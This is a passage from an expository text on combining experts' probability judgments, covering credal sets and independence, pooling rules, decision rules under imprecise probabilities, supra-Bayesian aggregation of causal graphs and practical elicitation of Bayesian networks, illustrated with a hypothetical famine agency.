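- **Strong independence:** the set contains every distribution that combines a permitted probability for one event with a permitted probability for the other by multiplying them, along with all the averages of these distributions.
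- **Epistemic irrelevance:** learning whether one event happened leaves the set of probabilities for the other unchanged.
- **Epistemic independence:** each event is epistemically irrelevant to the other.

Couso and colleagues compare several such concepts using balls drawn from urns. For the agency, suppose the probability of drought is between 50% and 80%, and that of instability is between 30% and 70%. The table shows the range of probabilities that both disasters happen or neither does, using the largest credal set each assumption allows.

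| Assumption | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Complete or strong independence | 38% | 62% |
| Epistemic independence | 32% | 68% |
| Drought epistemically irrelevant to instability | 30% | 70% |
| No assumption about the connection | 0% | 100% |

Epistemic irrelevance allows instability to have a 70% chance in drought years and a 30% chance in other years, or the reverse, since both figures are within the permitted range. Learning of a drought therefore doesn't change the agency's range for instability, even though some distributions in the set link the two strongly. But learning of instability changes the range for drought from 50–80% to about 30–90%, so irrelevance can hold in one direction without holding in the other.

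Epistemic independence excludes those extreme cases but still permits some dependence. For example, it allows a distribution in which drought has a 68% chance, and instability has a 70% chance if there is a drought and 37% otherwise. Strong independence excludes this distribution. In the table, strong independence gives the same range as complete independence, but its set is larger because it also includes averages of the distributions that complete independence allows. In many of these averages, the two disasters are dependent.

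The three researchers disagree about which concept to use when the two outcomes don't come from a chance mechanism, such as a random draw from an urn. Walley prefers the epistemic concepts, which concern only what someone would learn about one outcome from the other. Couso and Moral think strong independence is appropriate whenever causally unrelated processes produce the outcomes. Their view fits the famine experts better, since they treat drought and instability as independent for causal reasons.

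If every expert considers the disasters independent, the set of the experts' own distributions satisfies complete and epistemic independence. Making the set convex preserves only epistemic independence. Neither set satisfies strong independence, because neither includes a distribution that combines the pessimist's probability for drought with the optimist's probability for instability.

Adding that combination would lose another point on which the experts agree. Both put the chance of exactly one disaster at 18%, and every average of their distributions gives the same figure. But if drought has a 90% chance and instability a 10% chance, the chance of exactly one disaster is 82%. The agency should still add the combination if the pessimist could be right about drought and wrong about instability, because the set would otherwise exclude that possibility.

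### Which pooling conditions a set can meet

Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend the usual pooling conditions to rules that return a set of probability distributions. They prove that the convex set generated by the experts' distributions satisfies event-wise pooling, zero preservation, the marginalisation property, external Bayesianity and respect for complete unanimity. Among rules that return a single distribution, only a dictatorship can satisfy the last three together, by Genest's theorem.

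The rule works event by event because the group's range for famine depends only on the experts' probabilities for famine. It is externally Bayesian because the agency gets the same set whether it updates every distribution in the set on a new rain-gauge reading or asks the experts to update first.

The convex set also preserves shared judgments of epistemic irrelevance. If the agency keeps only the experts' own distributions, it meets all these conditions and also preserves complete independence. It then rejects the relief plan, as both the pessimist and the optimist do, whereas averaging and then multiplying would approve it. No single distribution could preserve all the experts' agreements without adopting one expert's whole opinion.

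A rule that returns the experts' opinions unchanged will almost inevitably preserve what they agree on. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that in one sense such a rule doesn't aggregate anything, but they argue that the set of opinions it returns still represents the group's opinion and that people can use it to reason and make decisions.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana also discuss an objection by Robert Nau, who considers experts whose opinions are themselves sets of distributions. Combining all the experts' sets can only increase the group's uncertainty as more experts join, and it can't give better-informed experts more weight. Keeping only the distributions that all the sets share might leave none. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that a larger group naturally has less common ground, and that it should become more certain by gathering evidence rather than by pooling. This is reasonable for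 a group starting an investigation together, but less helpful to an agency that has hired experts because some of them know more than others.

For the same reason, the agency may dislike the condition that the convex rule violates, which is that the group's opinion should change in the same way whether one expert or the whole group learns something. Dietrich and List use this condition to support multiplicative pooling. Stewart and Ojea Quintana think violating it is desirable because one person's private evidence isn't yet common ground. The agency can avoid losing such evidence by asking the experts to share it before they give their probabilities.

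Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Seamus Bradley's *Aggregating Belief Models* (2019) studies how to combine the opinions of people whose own probabilities are imprecise. Ojea Quintana's *Radical Pooling and Imprecise Probabilities* extends the common-ground approach to people who disagree about which possibilities exist, as scientists may during a revolution in their field. Experts who model different variables disagree in a similar but milder way.

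### A coin, the weather and two urns

Philosophers have considered the same question for epistemic peers, people with the same evidence and equal competence, who disagree. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler propose that the peers' new opinion must stay within the range of their old ones. It must also preserve any judgment of irrelevance they share, unless learning about the disagreement leads one of them to revise that judgment.

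In their example, one meteorologist puts the chance of rain in Riga at 40% and the chance that a biased coin lands heads at 20%. Another puts them at 55% and 60%. Averaging the two meteorologists' joint distributions gives a 20.5% probability of rain and heads together, while multiplying the averaged probabilities of rain and heads gives 19%.

Elkin and Wheeler describe a gambler who exploits this gap. The gambler pays the meteorologists €20.50 for a ticket worth €100 if the coin lands heads and it rains, and €60.75 for one worth €225 if it lands tails and it rains. Both prices are fair under the averaged distribution. But if the meteorologists still think the coin is irrelevant to the weather and multiply their averages, they should expect to lose about €1.88 on the two tickets together.

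The meteorologists could avoid the inconsistency by giving up independence. Elkin and Wheeler answer that the meteorologists would then have to be willing to pay to see the coin toss before forecasting the weather, which seems absurd.

Their alternative is to keep both distributions. The first meteorologist would pay at most 40 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it rains, and the second would sell one for no less than 55 cents. Since they are peers, each has reason to worry about offering a worse deal than the other would accept. Both should therefore buy only at 40 cents or less and sell only at 55 cents or more.

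Elkin and Wheeler allow convex sets but don't require them. They also warn against recording only the ranges. Two more meteorologists could join the original pair with the same separate probabilities for heads and rain, but with one thinking heads makes rain more likely and the other less likely. The ranges for heads, rain, and heads with rain would stay the same, but the group would no longer agree that the coin is irrelevant to rain. An agency therefore needs to keep its experts' full distributions to find out whether they agree on independence.

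Learning about a disagreement can also be a good reason to abandon a shared independence judgment. In another of Elkin and Wheeler's examples, two peers know that two urns hold the same mix of red and white balls, with 99 of one colour and one of the other. One peer is sure that most are red, and the other is sure that most are white. At first, each thinks the colour of a ball drawn from one urn is no evidence about the colour of a ball drawn from the other. Once they discover their disagreement, they should both treat the first ball as strong evidence about the second.

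Updating the two distributions separately would miss this. After a red ball, one distribution still gives red a 99% chance in the second urn, and the other still gives it 1%. The credal set has no weights to reflect that one peer has just predicted much better than the other. The range would stay the same however many red balls appeared, although Stewart and Ojea Quintana expect investigation to reduce uncertainty, and it often does. An agency that wants to learn which expert to trust needs to add something to the set, such as a prior probability that each expert is right.

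### When news makes the range wider

New information can make a credal set less precise, an effect called dilation. Suppose two experts each give drought a 50% chance and instability a 50% chance. Expert 1 thinks instability has a 90% chance after a drought and a 10% chance otherwise, while Expert 2 thinks the reverse. Once they learn whether a drought occurred, one expert gives instability a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, although both gave it 50% before.

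Before any news about the weather, the group's probability for instability is exactly 50%. A report of drought widens this to a range of 10% to 90%, and so does a report of no drought. The agency therefore knows in advance that a weather report will leave it less certain about instability.

This can lead a cautious agency to refuse free information. Suppose the agency judges programmes by their worst expected result, and a programme costs 40 and is worth 100 if instability occurs. Before the weather report, both experts expect the programme to be worth 50, so the agency would approve it. Whatever the report says, one expert will then expect the programme to be worth only 10, so the agency would reject it. The agency therefore has a reason today to avoid tomorrow's report.

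The widening reveals that the experts held opposite views about the effect of drought, which their original agreement on 50% had hidden. This kind of dilation doesn't occur if all the experts consider the two events independent, because learning about one event then doesn't change anyone's probability for the other.

### Choosing without a single probability

A group with one probability distribution and agreed values can choose the option with the highest expected value. With a credal set, different distributions may favour different options, and theorists have proposed several rules for choosing:

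- **Γ-maximin** (gamma-maximin) chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.
- **Maximality** rejects an option only if some other single option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
- **E-admissibility**, Levi's rule, allows an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.

Seidenfeld and colleagues show that these rules can give three different answers to the same problem. In the agency's case, suppose the chance of drought is anywhere from 25% to 75%. Plan A is worth 1 in a drought and 0 otherwise, Plan B is worth 0 in a drought and 1 otherwise, and Plan C is worth 0.4 either way.

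Under Γ-maximin, the agency chooses Plan C, because the other plans could have an expected value as low as 0.25. Maximality allows all three. E-admissibility allows A and B but not C, because A or B always has an expected value of at least 0.5. Tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B would have an expected value of 0.5 whatever the chance of drought, so it would be better than C. But under E-admissibility the agency still needs a further rule, or a judgment by someone in charge, to choose between A and B.

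The choice of rule also determines whether avoiding convexity preserves the experts' independence judgment. In the medical example, Γ-maximin chooses the weather plan even if the set contains only the two experts' distributions, because the plan's lowest expected value is 0.55 and each treatment's is 0.40. Maximality allows the weather plan too. Only E-admissibility, which requires that an option be best under some distribution in the set, excludes the plan, and only if the set leaves out the averages. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, find that the kind of independence at stake in Seidenfeld's examples has very strong consequences, which might be an argument for E-admissibility. An agency that keeps its experts' models separate to preserve independence therefore also has to check that its decision rule preserves it.

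## Treating experts' models as evidence

An agency can treat its experts' statements as data to learn which experts to trust. It starts with its own prior probabilities, judges how likely each expert would be to make different statements in different states of the world, and updates when it hears what they say. A decision maker who does this is called a supra-Bayesian. In *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs*, Maynard-Reid and Chajewska (2013) trace the approach to work by Robert Winkler in 1968 and Peter Morris in the 1970s.

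### The formula

Let s be a possible state of the world, and let e₁ to eₙ be the experts' statements. Bayes's rule gives

Pr(s | e₁, …, eₙ) = Pr(e₁, …, eₙ | s) × Pr(s) ÷ Pr(e₁, …, eₙ).

Pr(s) is the agency's prior. The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes as the decision maker's own measure of the experts' credibility. A competent expert's statement changes the agency's opinion a lot because the expert would say very different things in different states, whereas an incompetent expert would say much the same in any state and so hardly changes it.

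Morris (1977) proved in *Combining Expert Judgments* that a decision maker consulting a single calibrated expert about a continuous quantity should multiply the expert's probabilities by the prior and rescale. The same calculation for a single event can give a result outside the range of the two opinions, which averaging never does. If the agency puts the chance of famine at 60% and the expert says 80%, multiplying gives 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.08), or about 86%. As with multiplicative pooling, multiplying makes sense only if the expert's evidence is new to the agency. If the expert has already taken the agency's evidence into account, the agency should adopt the 80%.

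A supra-Bayesian agency doesn't need an axiom of independence preservation. Axioms help to choose among pooling formulas, but once the agency has stated its prior and its likelihood, the laws of probability determine the answer. The agency treats a shared independence judgment as evidence, and how strong that evidence is depends on how the experts came to share the judgment.

### From probabilities to arrows

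The states can also be causal graphs. The agency then needs a prior over graphs and a likelihood for what the experts would draw if each graph were the true one. This is infeasible without simplifying assumptions, even for small graphs. Four variables allow 543 DAGs, so three experts could submit about 160 million combinations of graphs, and the agency would need a probability for each combination for each possible true graph.

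Independence assumptions make the task manageable, as they did for the experts' own models. Suppose the agency considers one possible link at a time and assumes that the experts' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. The likelihood is then a product, and each expert needs only two numbers:

- **Hit rate:** the chance that the expert asserts a link that exists.
- **False-alarm rate:** the chance that the expert asserts a link that doesn't exist.

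Take the direct arrow from conflict to famine, which two of the three original famine experts drew. Suppose the agency's prior for the arrow is 0.3, and each expert has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. If the arrow exists, the chance of two assertions and one denial from these particular experts is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The posterior is therefore

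(0.3 × 0.128) ÷ (0.3 × 0.128 + 0.7 × 0.032) ≈ 0.63.

Each assertion multiplies the agency's odds by four and each denial divides them by four, so this panel multiplies them by four. An agency with a prior of 10% would end at 31% and reject a link that a majority vote accepts. If its readers have different priors, the agency could publish the multiplier for them to apply to their own prior odds.

The third expert may also have left the arrow out because the question never came up, rather than to deny the link. If so, the agency should ignore the omission, and the probability rises from 63% to 87%.

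### When two experts share a source

Suppose the two experts who assert the link both took it from the same textbook. The second assertion then adds no evidence. The first assertion and the third expert's denial cancel out, so the agency's estimate stays at 30%, where it started.

Often the agency will suspect copying but not know whether it happened. The table covers the case where the second expert may have repeated the first one's answer, and otherwise judged the link independently at the same rates.

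| Chance that the second expert copied | Probability of the link |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 25% | 48% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 30% |

Even a one-in-four chance of copying is enough to bring the link below even odds.

The same reasoning applies to missing arrows, on which shared independence depends. If all three experts leave out an arrow and their errors are independent, the probability that the arrow exists falls from 30% to 0.7%. If they all rely on one textbook, it falls only to about 10%. Independence preservation would treat the two cases alike.

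Treating experts' models as evidence also gives less protection to agreement reached for conflicting reasons. The two experts who drew opposite chains through conflict, the harvest and emigration agreed on an independence. Suppose the agency is sure that both links exist, trusts the experts equally about direction, and treats their errors about the two links as independent. Each of the four ways of directing the links then has a probability of 25%, and the independence fails in one of them, the collider.

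However, working link by link can lose agreement worth keeping. The arrow from conflict to yield also has two supporters among the three famine experts, so its probability is also 63%. If the agency treats the two arrows as independent, there is a 14% chance that neither exists and conflict has no effect on famine, even though all three experts believe it has one. The experts agree about the whole path, which a likelihood for single arrows doesn't take into account.

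### Many weak experts

Richardson and Domingos (2003), in *Learning with Knowledge from Multiple Experts*, turned this approach into a working method. Each expert draws a graph, which may even contain loops. For each pair of variables, the method assigns a probability to the expert adding a false arrow, leaving out a real one or reversing one. It assumes that experts err independently, both of one another and from pair to pair. The prior gives every arrow a small probability and rules out graphs with loops. Observed data can then update the result, so that

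Pr(graph | experts, data) ∝ Pr(graph) × Pr(experts | graph) × Pr(data | graph),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Richardson (2004), in *Learning and Inference in Collective Knowledge Bases*, tested the method with simulated experts on four standard networks. The experts made many errors, leaving out 40% of the real arrows, reversing another 10%, and drawing false arrows between 5% of the unrelated pairs. For a weather network with 56 variables and 66 arrows, such an expert would draw about 33 correct arrows and 74 false ones. Depending on the network, one expert closed 47% to 57% of the gap in accuracy between an empty graph and the true graph, and ten experts closed 93% to 98%.

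These simulated experts made independent mistakes, as the method assumes, so they rarely drew the same false arrow. If ten experts had all learned from the same mistaken textbook, combining their models would have worked little better than using one expert's model.

Richardson also recruited nine computer users to list the causes of printer problems in a network of 76 variables. When the graph came from the volunteers and only the probabilities were learned from data, their combined graph predicted better than geometric pooling of their nine separate models, and better than all but the best individual model. When the data could also revise the graph, the methods predicted about equally well, though the combined graph was still closer to the true structure than one learned from data alone. In half of these tests, the volunteers had already studied the true network with explanations, so those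 results are a weak guide to what real experts know.

### Estimating how reliable the experts are

With enough data, the agency can choose the hit and false-alarm rates that make the combined model predict best, as Richardson did. Without data, it can try to infer the rates from the pattern of agreement among the experts.

Amirkhani, Rahmati and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting Experts’ Knowledge for Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks*, assigned each expert three rates: stating a real link in the right direction, stating it in the wrong direction, and recognising that a link is absent. Experts could leave a pair of variables blank, and the method ignored the blanks. Amirkhani and colleagues compared two ways of handling the unknown rates.

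One way to handle the experts' unknown rates was expectation-maximisation, which starts with a guess about the rates, uses it to estimate which links exist, re-estimates each expert's rates from those links, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) likewise estimate annotators' reliability without knowing the right answers. The other way was to average over all the rates an expert might have, instead of choosing a single estimate.

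On a hospital monitoring network with 37 variables, a graph learned from 1,000 simulated cases alone had about 30 errors. Adding ten good simulated experts cut this to about 13 with estimated rates and 14 with averaging. With ten weak experts, estimating the rates raised the errors to 35, while averaging lowered them to 28.

Amirkhani and colleagues then asked radiologists about the links among 16 variables in breast cancer diagnosis, and seven replied. The researchers had built the reference network earlier with other radiologists, so the scores partly measure agreement among radiologists. The table shows the average number of errors across four sizes of simulated dataset.

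| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| Data alone | 8.8 |
| Majority vote of the radiologists | 32.0 |
| Data and radiologists, estimated rates | 20.3 |
| Data and radiologists, averaging over rates | 7.3 |

Estimating the rates did much worse than ignoring the radiologists. The estimates were based only on how the radiologists' answers compared with one another, so any errors they shared would have counted as correct answers. Averaging over the rates helped a little, but it started from the radiologists' true average accuracy, which an agency wouldn't know. Moderate mistakes in that starting point hurt this method less than they hurt one that gave every radiologist the same fixed rates.

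The radiologists' missing arrows were weaker evidence than their stated ones, although independence judgments rest on missing arrows. On average, the radiologists stated 55% of the real links in the right direction and 13% in the wrong one, and recognised 67% of the absent links as absent. At these rates, drawing an arrow multiplies the odds that it is real, rather than that there is no link, by about 3.3, while leaving it out divides those odds by only about 2.1.

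### Test questions and schools of thought

The analyst can also base the likelihood on test questions whose answers are already known. *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement* (Hartley and French, 2020) uses such questions to correct overconfidence. Suppose an expert estimates a quantity at 50 and is 90% sure it lies between 20 and 80. If that expert's past ranges were too narrow by a factor of 1.5, the method widens this one to 5–95.

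According to Hartley and French, early Bayesian models skipped this correction and treated experts as interchangeable, which often made the combined opinion far too certain. Their own model also sorts experts into groups with similar backgrounds or schools of thought. It treats each member's opinion as a variation on the group's, and each group's as a variation on an overall view, so ten experts from one school count for less than ten from different schools.

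Hartley and French group experts who gave similar answers to the test questions. But two experts can give similar answers because both know the truth, so the method could put two excellent, independent experts in one group and give them less weight. Shared mistakes would be better evidence than similar answers that experts drew on the same source.

Test questions suit quantities better than causal graphs. To test experts on causal graphs, an agency would need causal links that it already understands and that resemble the disputed ones, and for famine it may have few. Hartley and French confine their method to problems whose structure is clear enough for Bayesian methods. They also report that practitioners have used Bayesian methods less than pooling, because the results are sensitive to the inputs and the likelihood is hard to specify.

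### Reconstructing the experts' combined data

Maynard-Reid and Chajewska imagine doctors who have each seen many patients and no longer remember the individual cases, but whose probabilities still reflect them. The best group opinion would be that of a doctor who had seen all the patients.

If the doctors saw different patients and each doctor's probabilities match the frequencies among their own patients, linear pooling gives exactly this opinion when each doctor's weight is their share of all the patients. If the doctors also started with prior opinions, the formula has to subtract the effect of those priors, but this correction becomes negligible as the number of patients grows.

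On this account, shared independence has no special claim to survive. In an example from Maynard-Reid and Chajewska, adapted here to famine, two experts have each observed six seasons:

| Season | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought and instability | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Drought only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Instability only | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Expert 1 saw instability in half of the drought seasons and half of the other seasons, and Expert 2 saw it in two-thirds of each. Both conclude that drought and instability are independent. In their combined data, however, instability occurred in 60% of drought seasons and 57% of the others. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska chose the numbers to make the combined frequencies match the true probabilities. The link is therefore real, and both experts missed it because their data were limited.

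But twelve seasons are far too few to establish such a small difference. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska's method for combining Bayesian networks takes this into account. It averages the experts' distributions, then searches for the graph that best balances fit against complexity. By that standard, an arrow between drought and instability wouldn't be worth adding until the experts had seen more than 10,000 seasons in these proportions, so the group's graph would leave out the link even though the averaged distribution contains it.

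In tests with two simulated experts, the method came close to what someone could learn from the combined data. Learning from artificial cases generated from each expert's network did worse than either expert alone, often by a factor of ten.

One test involved a doctor in San Francisco, whose patients were less likely to smoke, and one in Cincinnati, whose patients were less likely to have visited Asia. The combined network described the two cities' patients together better than either doctor's network did. But as with other merged records, combining the cities links smoking with visits to Asia, even though the two are unrelated within each city. That link would mislead a doctor who works in only one of them.

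The argument for linear pooling also fails if the experts have seen many of the same cases, because averaging then counts those cases more than once. Famine researchers, for example, may all have studied the same few well-known famines. The argument fails too if experts base their independence judgments on an understanding of mechanisms, because their confidence then doesn't come from counting cases.

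### Averaging over models

Bayesian model averaging applies the same idea to whole models. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) traces its literature back to Morris's work on experts. The agency lists candidate models M₁, M₂ and so on, gives each a prior probability of being true, and updates on the evidence. Its prediction is

Pr(A | evidence) = Σ Pr(Mₖ | evidence) × Pr(A | Mₖ, evidence).

The prediction has the form of a linear pool, so it can link drought with instability even if every candidate model treats them as independent. As with Schwarz's coin, the link reflects uncertainty about which model is right. But the weights change as evidence arrives. If the pessimist's and optimist's models start with equal weight, the chance of both disasters exceeds the product of their separate chances by 0.16, as in the earlier example. After seven droughts in ten years, the odds favour the pessimist's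 model by 6,561 to 1, and the difference shrinks to about 0.0001.

Because the agency keeps each model's arrows, it can also average the models' predictions about interventions. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of famine by 20 percentage points if conflict affects famine directly, and would have no effect otherwise. With a 63% probability for the arrow from conflict to famine, the expected reduction is about 12.6 points.

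### When no expert is right

The ten-year record also shows how model averaging can go wrong. Droughts came in 70% of years, while the pessimist predicted 90% and the optimist 10%. The agency now puts the chance of drought at almost 90%, because the pessimist's model fits the record better than the optimist's. It also puts the chance of instability at almost 90%, though it has looked at no evidence about politics. If the same pattern continued for a century, the agency would become even more certain of the pessimist's model.

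The mistake is assuming that one of the two models is true. The agency can add a third model that leaves the chance of drought open, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand. If all three start with equal weight, the open model has 61% of the weight after seven droughts in ten years, and nearly all of it after 70 in 100. By then, its estimate of the chance of drought is close to 70%.

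Supra-Bayesian methods in general don't require any expert to be right. Richardson and Domingos treat each expert's graph as a distorted copy of the truth, so the most probable graph can differ from every graph the experts drew. But their method considers only graphs over the listed variables, so if nobody listed the main cause of famine, more evidence about the experts won't reveal it.

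## Building one Bayesian network from several experts in practice

Experts who build a network together must first list its variables, and in applied work they usually do this through discussion. Environmental and medical risk assessors usually bring the experts together, settle on one network and then fill in its probabilities, which amounts to two-stage aggregation with discussion in place of a vote. They seldom fuse finished graphs or put a prior on their experts' errors.

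### The usual steps

A typical project has five steps:

1. Choose the variables and divide each into states, such as high and low. Experts usually agree on these through discussion, often starting from a modeller's review of the literature.
2. Draw the arrows. Most groups again discuss until they agree, though some score each possible link and keep those with high scores.
3. Fill in the probability tables. Experts often do this privately.
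4. Combine the tables. Groups with private estimates average them, and other groups discuss the numbers until one set remains.
5. Check the result. Experts look at whether the network behaves sensibly in familiar cases, and some projects also ask people who had no part in building it.

Projects differ in how much they use discussion and how much they use arithmetic to combine experts' judgements. *Modelling seasonal habitat suitability for wide-ranging species*, on wild pigs in northern Australia, describes 18 experts who worked alone or in small groups and then talked until the panel agreed on the variables, their states and the structure. The experts assessed a few key scenarios for each probability table without that discussion, and software interpolated the rest. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, describe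 a polar bear network whose eight experts circulated a spreadsheet until they reached a consensus. This left a single set of tables, from which the experts' disagreements can't be recovered. *Predicting the causative pathogen among children with pneumonia* describes four workshops and five surveys with six to eight experts. The modellers used problems in the model to decide what to ask next.

### BARD and its experiments

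BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi) is an online system that guides people with no training in Bayesian networks through the whole process of building one. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded it as a possible aid for analysts. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020) describe six stages: exploring the problem, choosing variables, drawing arrows, entering probabilities, testing the network on scenarios, and writing a report.

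At each stage in BARD, participants first work alone. They can see others' answers only after publishing their own, and then discuss them anonymously and revise. This follows the Delphi method, which uses anonymity and repeated private answers to stop confident or senior people from dominating. A facilitator can merge the members' work into a group network, or the group can adopt whichever member's network is rated highest. Agreement can therefore come from discussion, from something like a vote, or from the facilitator's judgment.

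*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 teams using BARD with 58 individuals who used Google's office software and received training in pen-and-paper probability methods. Of the 256 people who started, about half in each condition dropped out. Teams had about five active members in a typical week. Everyone worked on three problems over five weeks, and markers scored their reports against a fixed list of points.

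| Problem | Maximum score | Individuals | BARD teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The kernel error problem involves a collider, where confirming one cause should lower the probability of another. The cyberattack problem involves two pieces of evidence that are not independent. Across the three problems, the teams' lead was 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores, which is very large for a reasoning aid.

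The experiment can't separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of teamwork, because the comparison group worked alone and without the software. In an earlier experiment, *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, people using BARD alone earned 48% of the available points, against 32% for a comparison group without it. In the team experiment, teams using BARD earned 41% and the comparison group earned 17%. The effect size doubled, which Korb and colleagues take as some evidence that teamwork helped. But it grew because the comparison group did much worse, and the teams scored lower than the solo BARD users had. The two experiments are also hard to compare because participants in the earlier one worked in a laboratory and earned bonuses for good answers.

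Korb and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a third experiment, in which people drew a causal graph, saw graphs they believed came from their group, and then revised their own. The revised graphs were substantially better, with effects of 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. But the researchers had selected the graphs people saw, so the experiment shows that people can learn from a suitable set of alternatives, not that they would learn from whatever a real group produces.

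BARD's problems also stated the exact probabilities and had correct solutions. Participants had to turn a written description into a network, but they didn't have to reconcile different beliefs about the world, which is the harder task for a panel of famine experts.

### Bees, weather and disease

Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the response of pollinator abundance to environmental pressures*, faced that task when they estimated how pollinators in the UK respond to their surroundings. A literature search and consultations with specialists had already produced the network's structure. In it, weather and the environment affect honey bees, other bees and other pollinators, such as hoverflies, while disease affects only honey bees.

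The team imposed the last restriction, that disease has no effect on wild pollinators, because policy can reduce disease directly only in managed hives. An expert could accept this for the exercise while believing that wild bees fall ill too, so anyone who later read the missing arrows as the experts' causal judgments would be mistaken.

Eleven experts agreed to attend a workshop, and ten supplied the estimates, according to Blomaard and colleagues. The team cut each variable to two states to finish in time. The tables still had 32 entries, but each pair had to sum to one, so only 16 were free to vary. With three states for weather, environment and disease, the experts would have had to supply 45 free values. The group also had to define the states. For honey bees, for example, "good" abundance meant losing no more than 30% of colonies over winter.

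The experts followed a protocol called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert privately gave the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best estimate, in that order so that the best estimate would not anchor the other two. They discussed the anonymous results and then privately estimated again. They did not have to agree, because their final estimates were combined arithmetically. The experts also answered test questions with known answers, but their scores did not differ significantly, so the final tables gave everyone equal weight.

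In *Where the Bee Sucks*, Barons and Shenvi (2022) built on these estimates to make a larger network with yearly time steps, and used it to compare policies. The table shows the chance of good abundance immediately after each change.

| Change | Honey bees | Other bees | Other pollinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 28.2% | 29.9% |
| Low pesticide use | 18.6% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| Low disease and pest pressure | 39.3% | 28.3% | 29.9% |
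| Both | 44.3% | 35.3% | 36.8% |

In the network, reducing disease has almost no effect on wild pollinators, largely because of the earlier decision to let disease affect only honey bees. Barons and Shenvi checked the network with a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much learning about one variable would reveal about another. The honey bee variable was most sensitive to disease and pest pressure, followed by the environment. Experts can use such a check to see whether the network behaves as they intended, but not whether real bee populations behave that way.

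### Dividing a network among panels

Barons and Shenvi also show how separate organisations could maintain one network. They assign each of its ten variables to a panel. The UK's weather service would handle weather, for example, and other panels would handle pesticides, land use or food supply. Each panel would use its own model and data, and pass on only the probabilities the shared network needs. Barons and Shenvi supplied the panels' figures themselves, from the earlier workshop and published reports, so they have not shown how real panels would cooperate.

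Multiplying the panels' tables assumes that nothing outside the network connects their estimates. Suppose the weather panel thinks unusual weather has a 60% chance if warming is strong and 20% otherwise, and the pesticide panel gives the same figures for heavy pesticide use. If strong warming has a 50% chance, each panel reports 40%, and multiplying them gives a 16% chance of both. The correct figure is the average of 0.6 × 0.6 and 0.2 × 0.2, or 20%.

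The remedy that Barons and Shenvi describe is to give any shared factor its own panel. In their example, if two panels' judgements depend on the price of oil, a third panel should forecast it, and the first two should state their probabilities for each possible price. This works only if somebody notices the shared factor, which is difficult when each panel keeps its model to itself.

### Asking for fewer probabilities

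Dividing the work among experts doesn't make the probability tables any smaller. The table for an effect with ten two-valued causes has 1,024 rows, too many for any expert to fill in carefully. *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) discusses asking experts for part of a table and calculating the rest.

The oldest common shortcut is the noisy-OR model. The expert states only the chance pᵢ that each cause would produce the effect by itself. If several causes are present, the model assumes that each fails or succeeds independently of the others, so

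Pr(no effect) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Ten causes then need ten numbers. A "leaky" version adds one more for causes outside the model.

Suppose drought and conflict each have a 5% chance of causing famine on their own. Noisy-OR then gives about a 10% chance when both occur. It therefore can't represent the opinion of an expert who puts that chance at 90% because they think imports can replace a failed harvest unless fighting blocks the roads.

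Noisy-OR also adds an independence that doesn't appear in the graph. If drought and conflict are independent beforehand, they remain independent given that no famine occurred, because the probability of no famine given the two causes is a product of one factor for each cause. With a 50% chance of each cause and no leak, the chance of conflict in a year without famine is 49%, whether or not there was a drought. For the expert who worries about blocked roads, the chance of conflict falls to about 10% if there was a drought but no famine.

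Blomaard and colleagues cite research in which a generalised form of noisy-OR fitted up to half of the tables in two of three existing networks. This form is therefore often reasonable, but an agency should ask whether the causes interact before applying it to a table.

Interpolation methods start from anchor cases instead. In the InterBeta method, experts describe the effect when all causes are at their best and when all are at their worst. Each row in between gets a weight from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the method mixes the parameters of the two anchor distributions in that proportion. For honey bees, the experts would describe two rows and the method would fill in the other six. *Relieving the Elicitation Burden of Bayesian Belief Networks* presents a related method that interpolates linearly between a limited number of assessed probabilities.

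If W is an ordinary average over the causes, bad weather lowers it by the same amount whether disease is high or low. This assumes that each cause contributes independently of the others, which would be wrong for a disease that kills bees only in unusual weather. With a geometric average, one cause at its worst makes W zero, so high disease pressure alone would be as bad as high disease pressure, unusual weather and a poor environment together. Blomaard and colleagues propose a modified geometric average that avoids this.

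Blomaard and colleagues tested the shortcuts on tables that experts had filled in completely and on simulated tables. The best version of InterBeta also gave each cause its own weight. A computer chose the inputs that best reproduced each full table, so the results show how well the methods can do with ideal answers. Blomaard and colleagues know of no structured protocol for getting the weights from experts, who may find them harder to judge than the probabilities they replace.

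### Thirty-five experts on COVID-19

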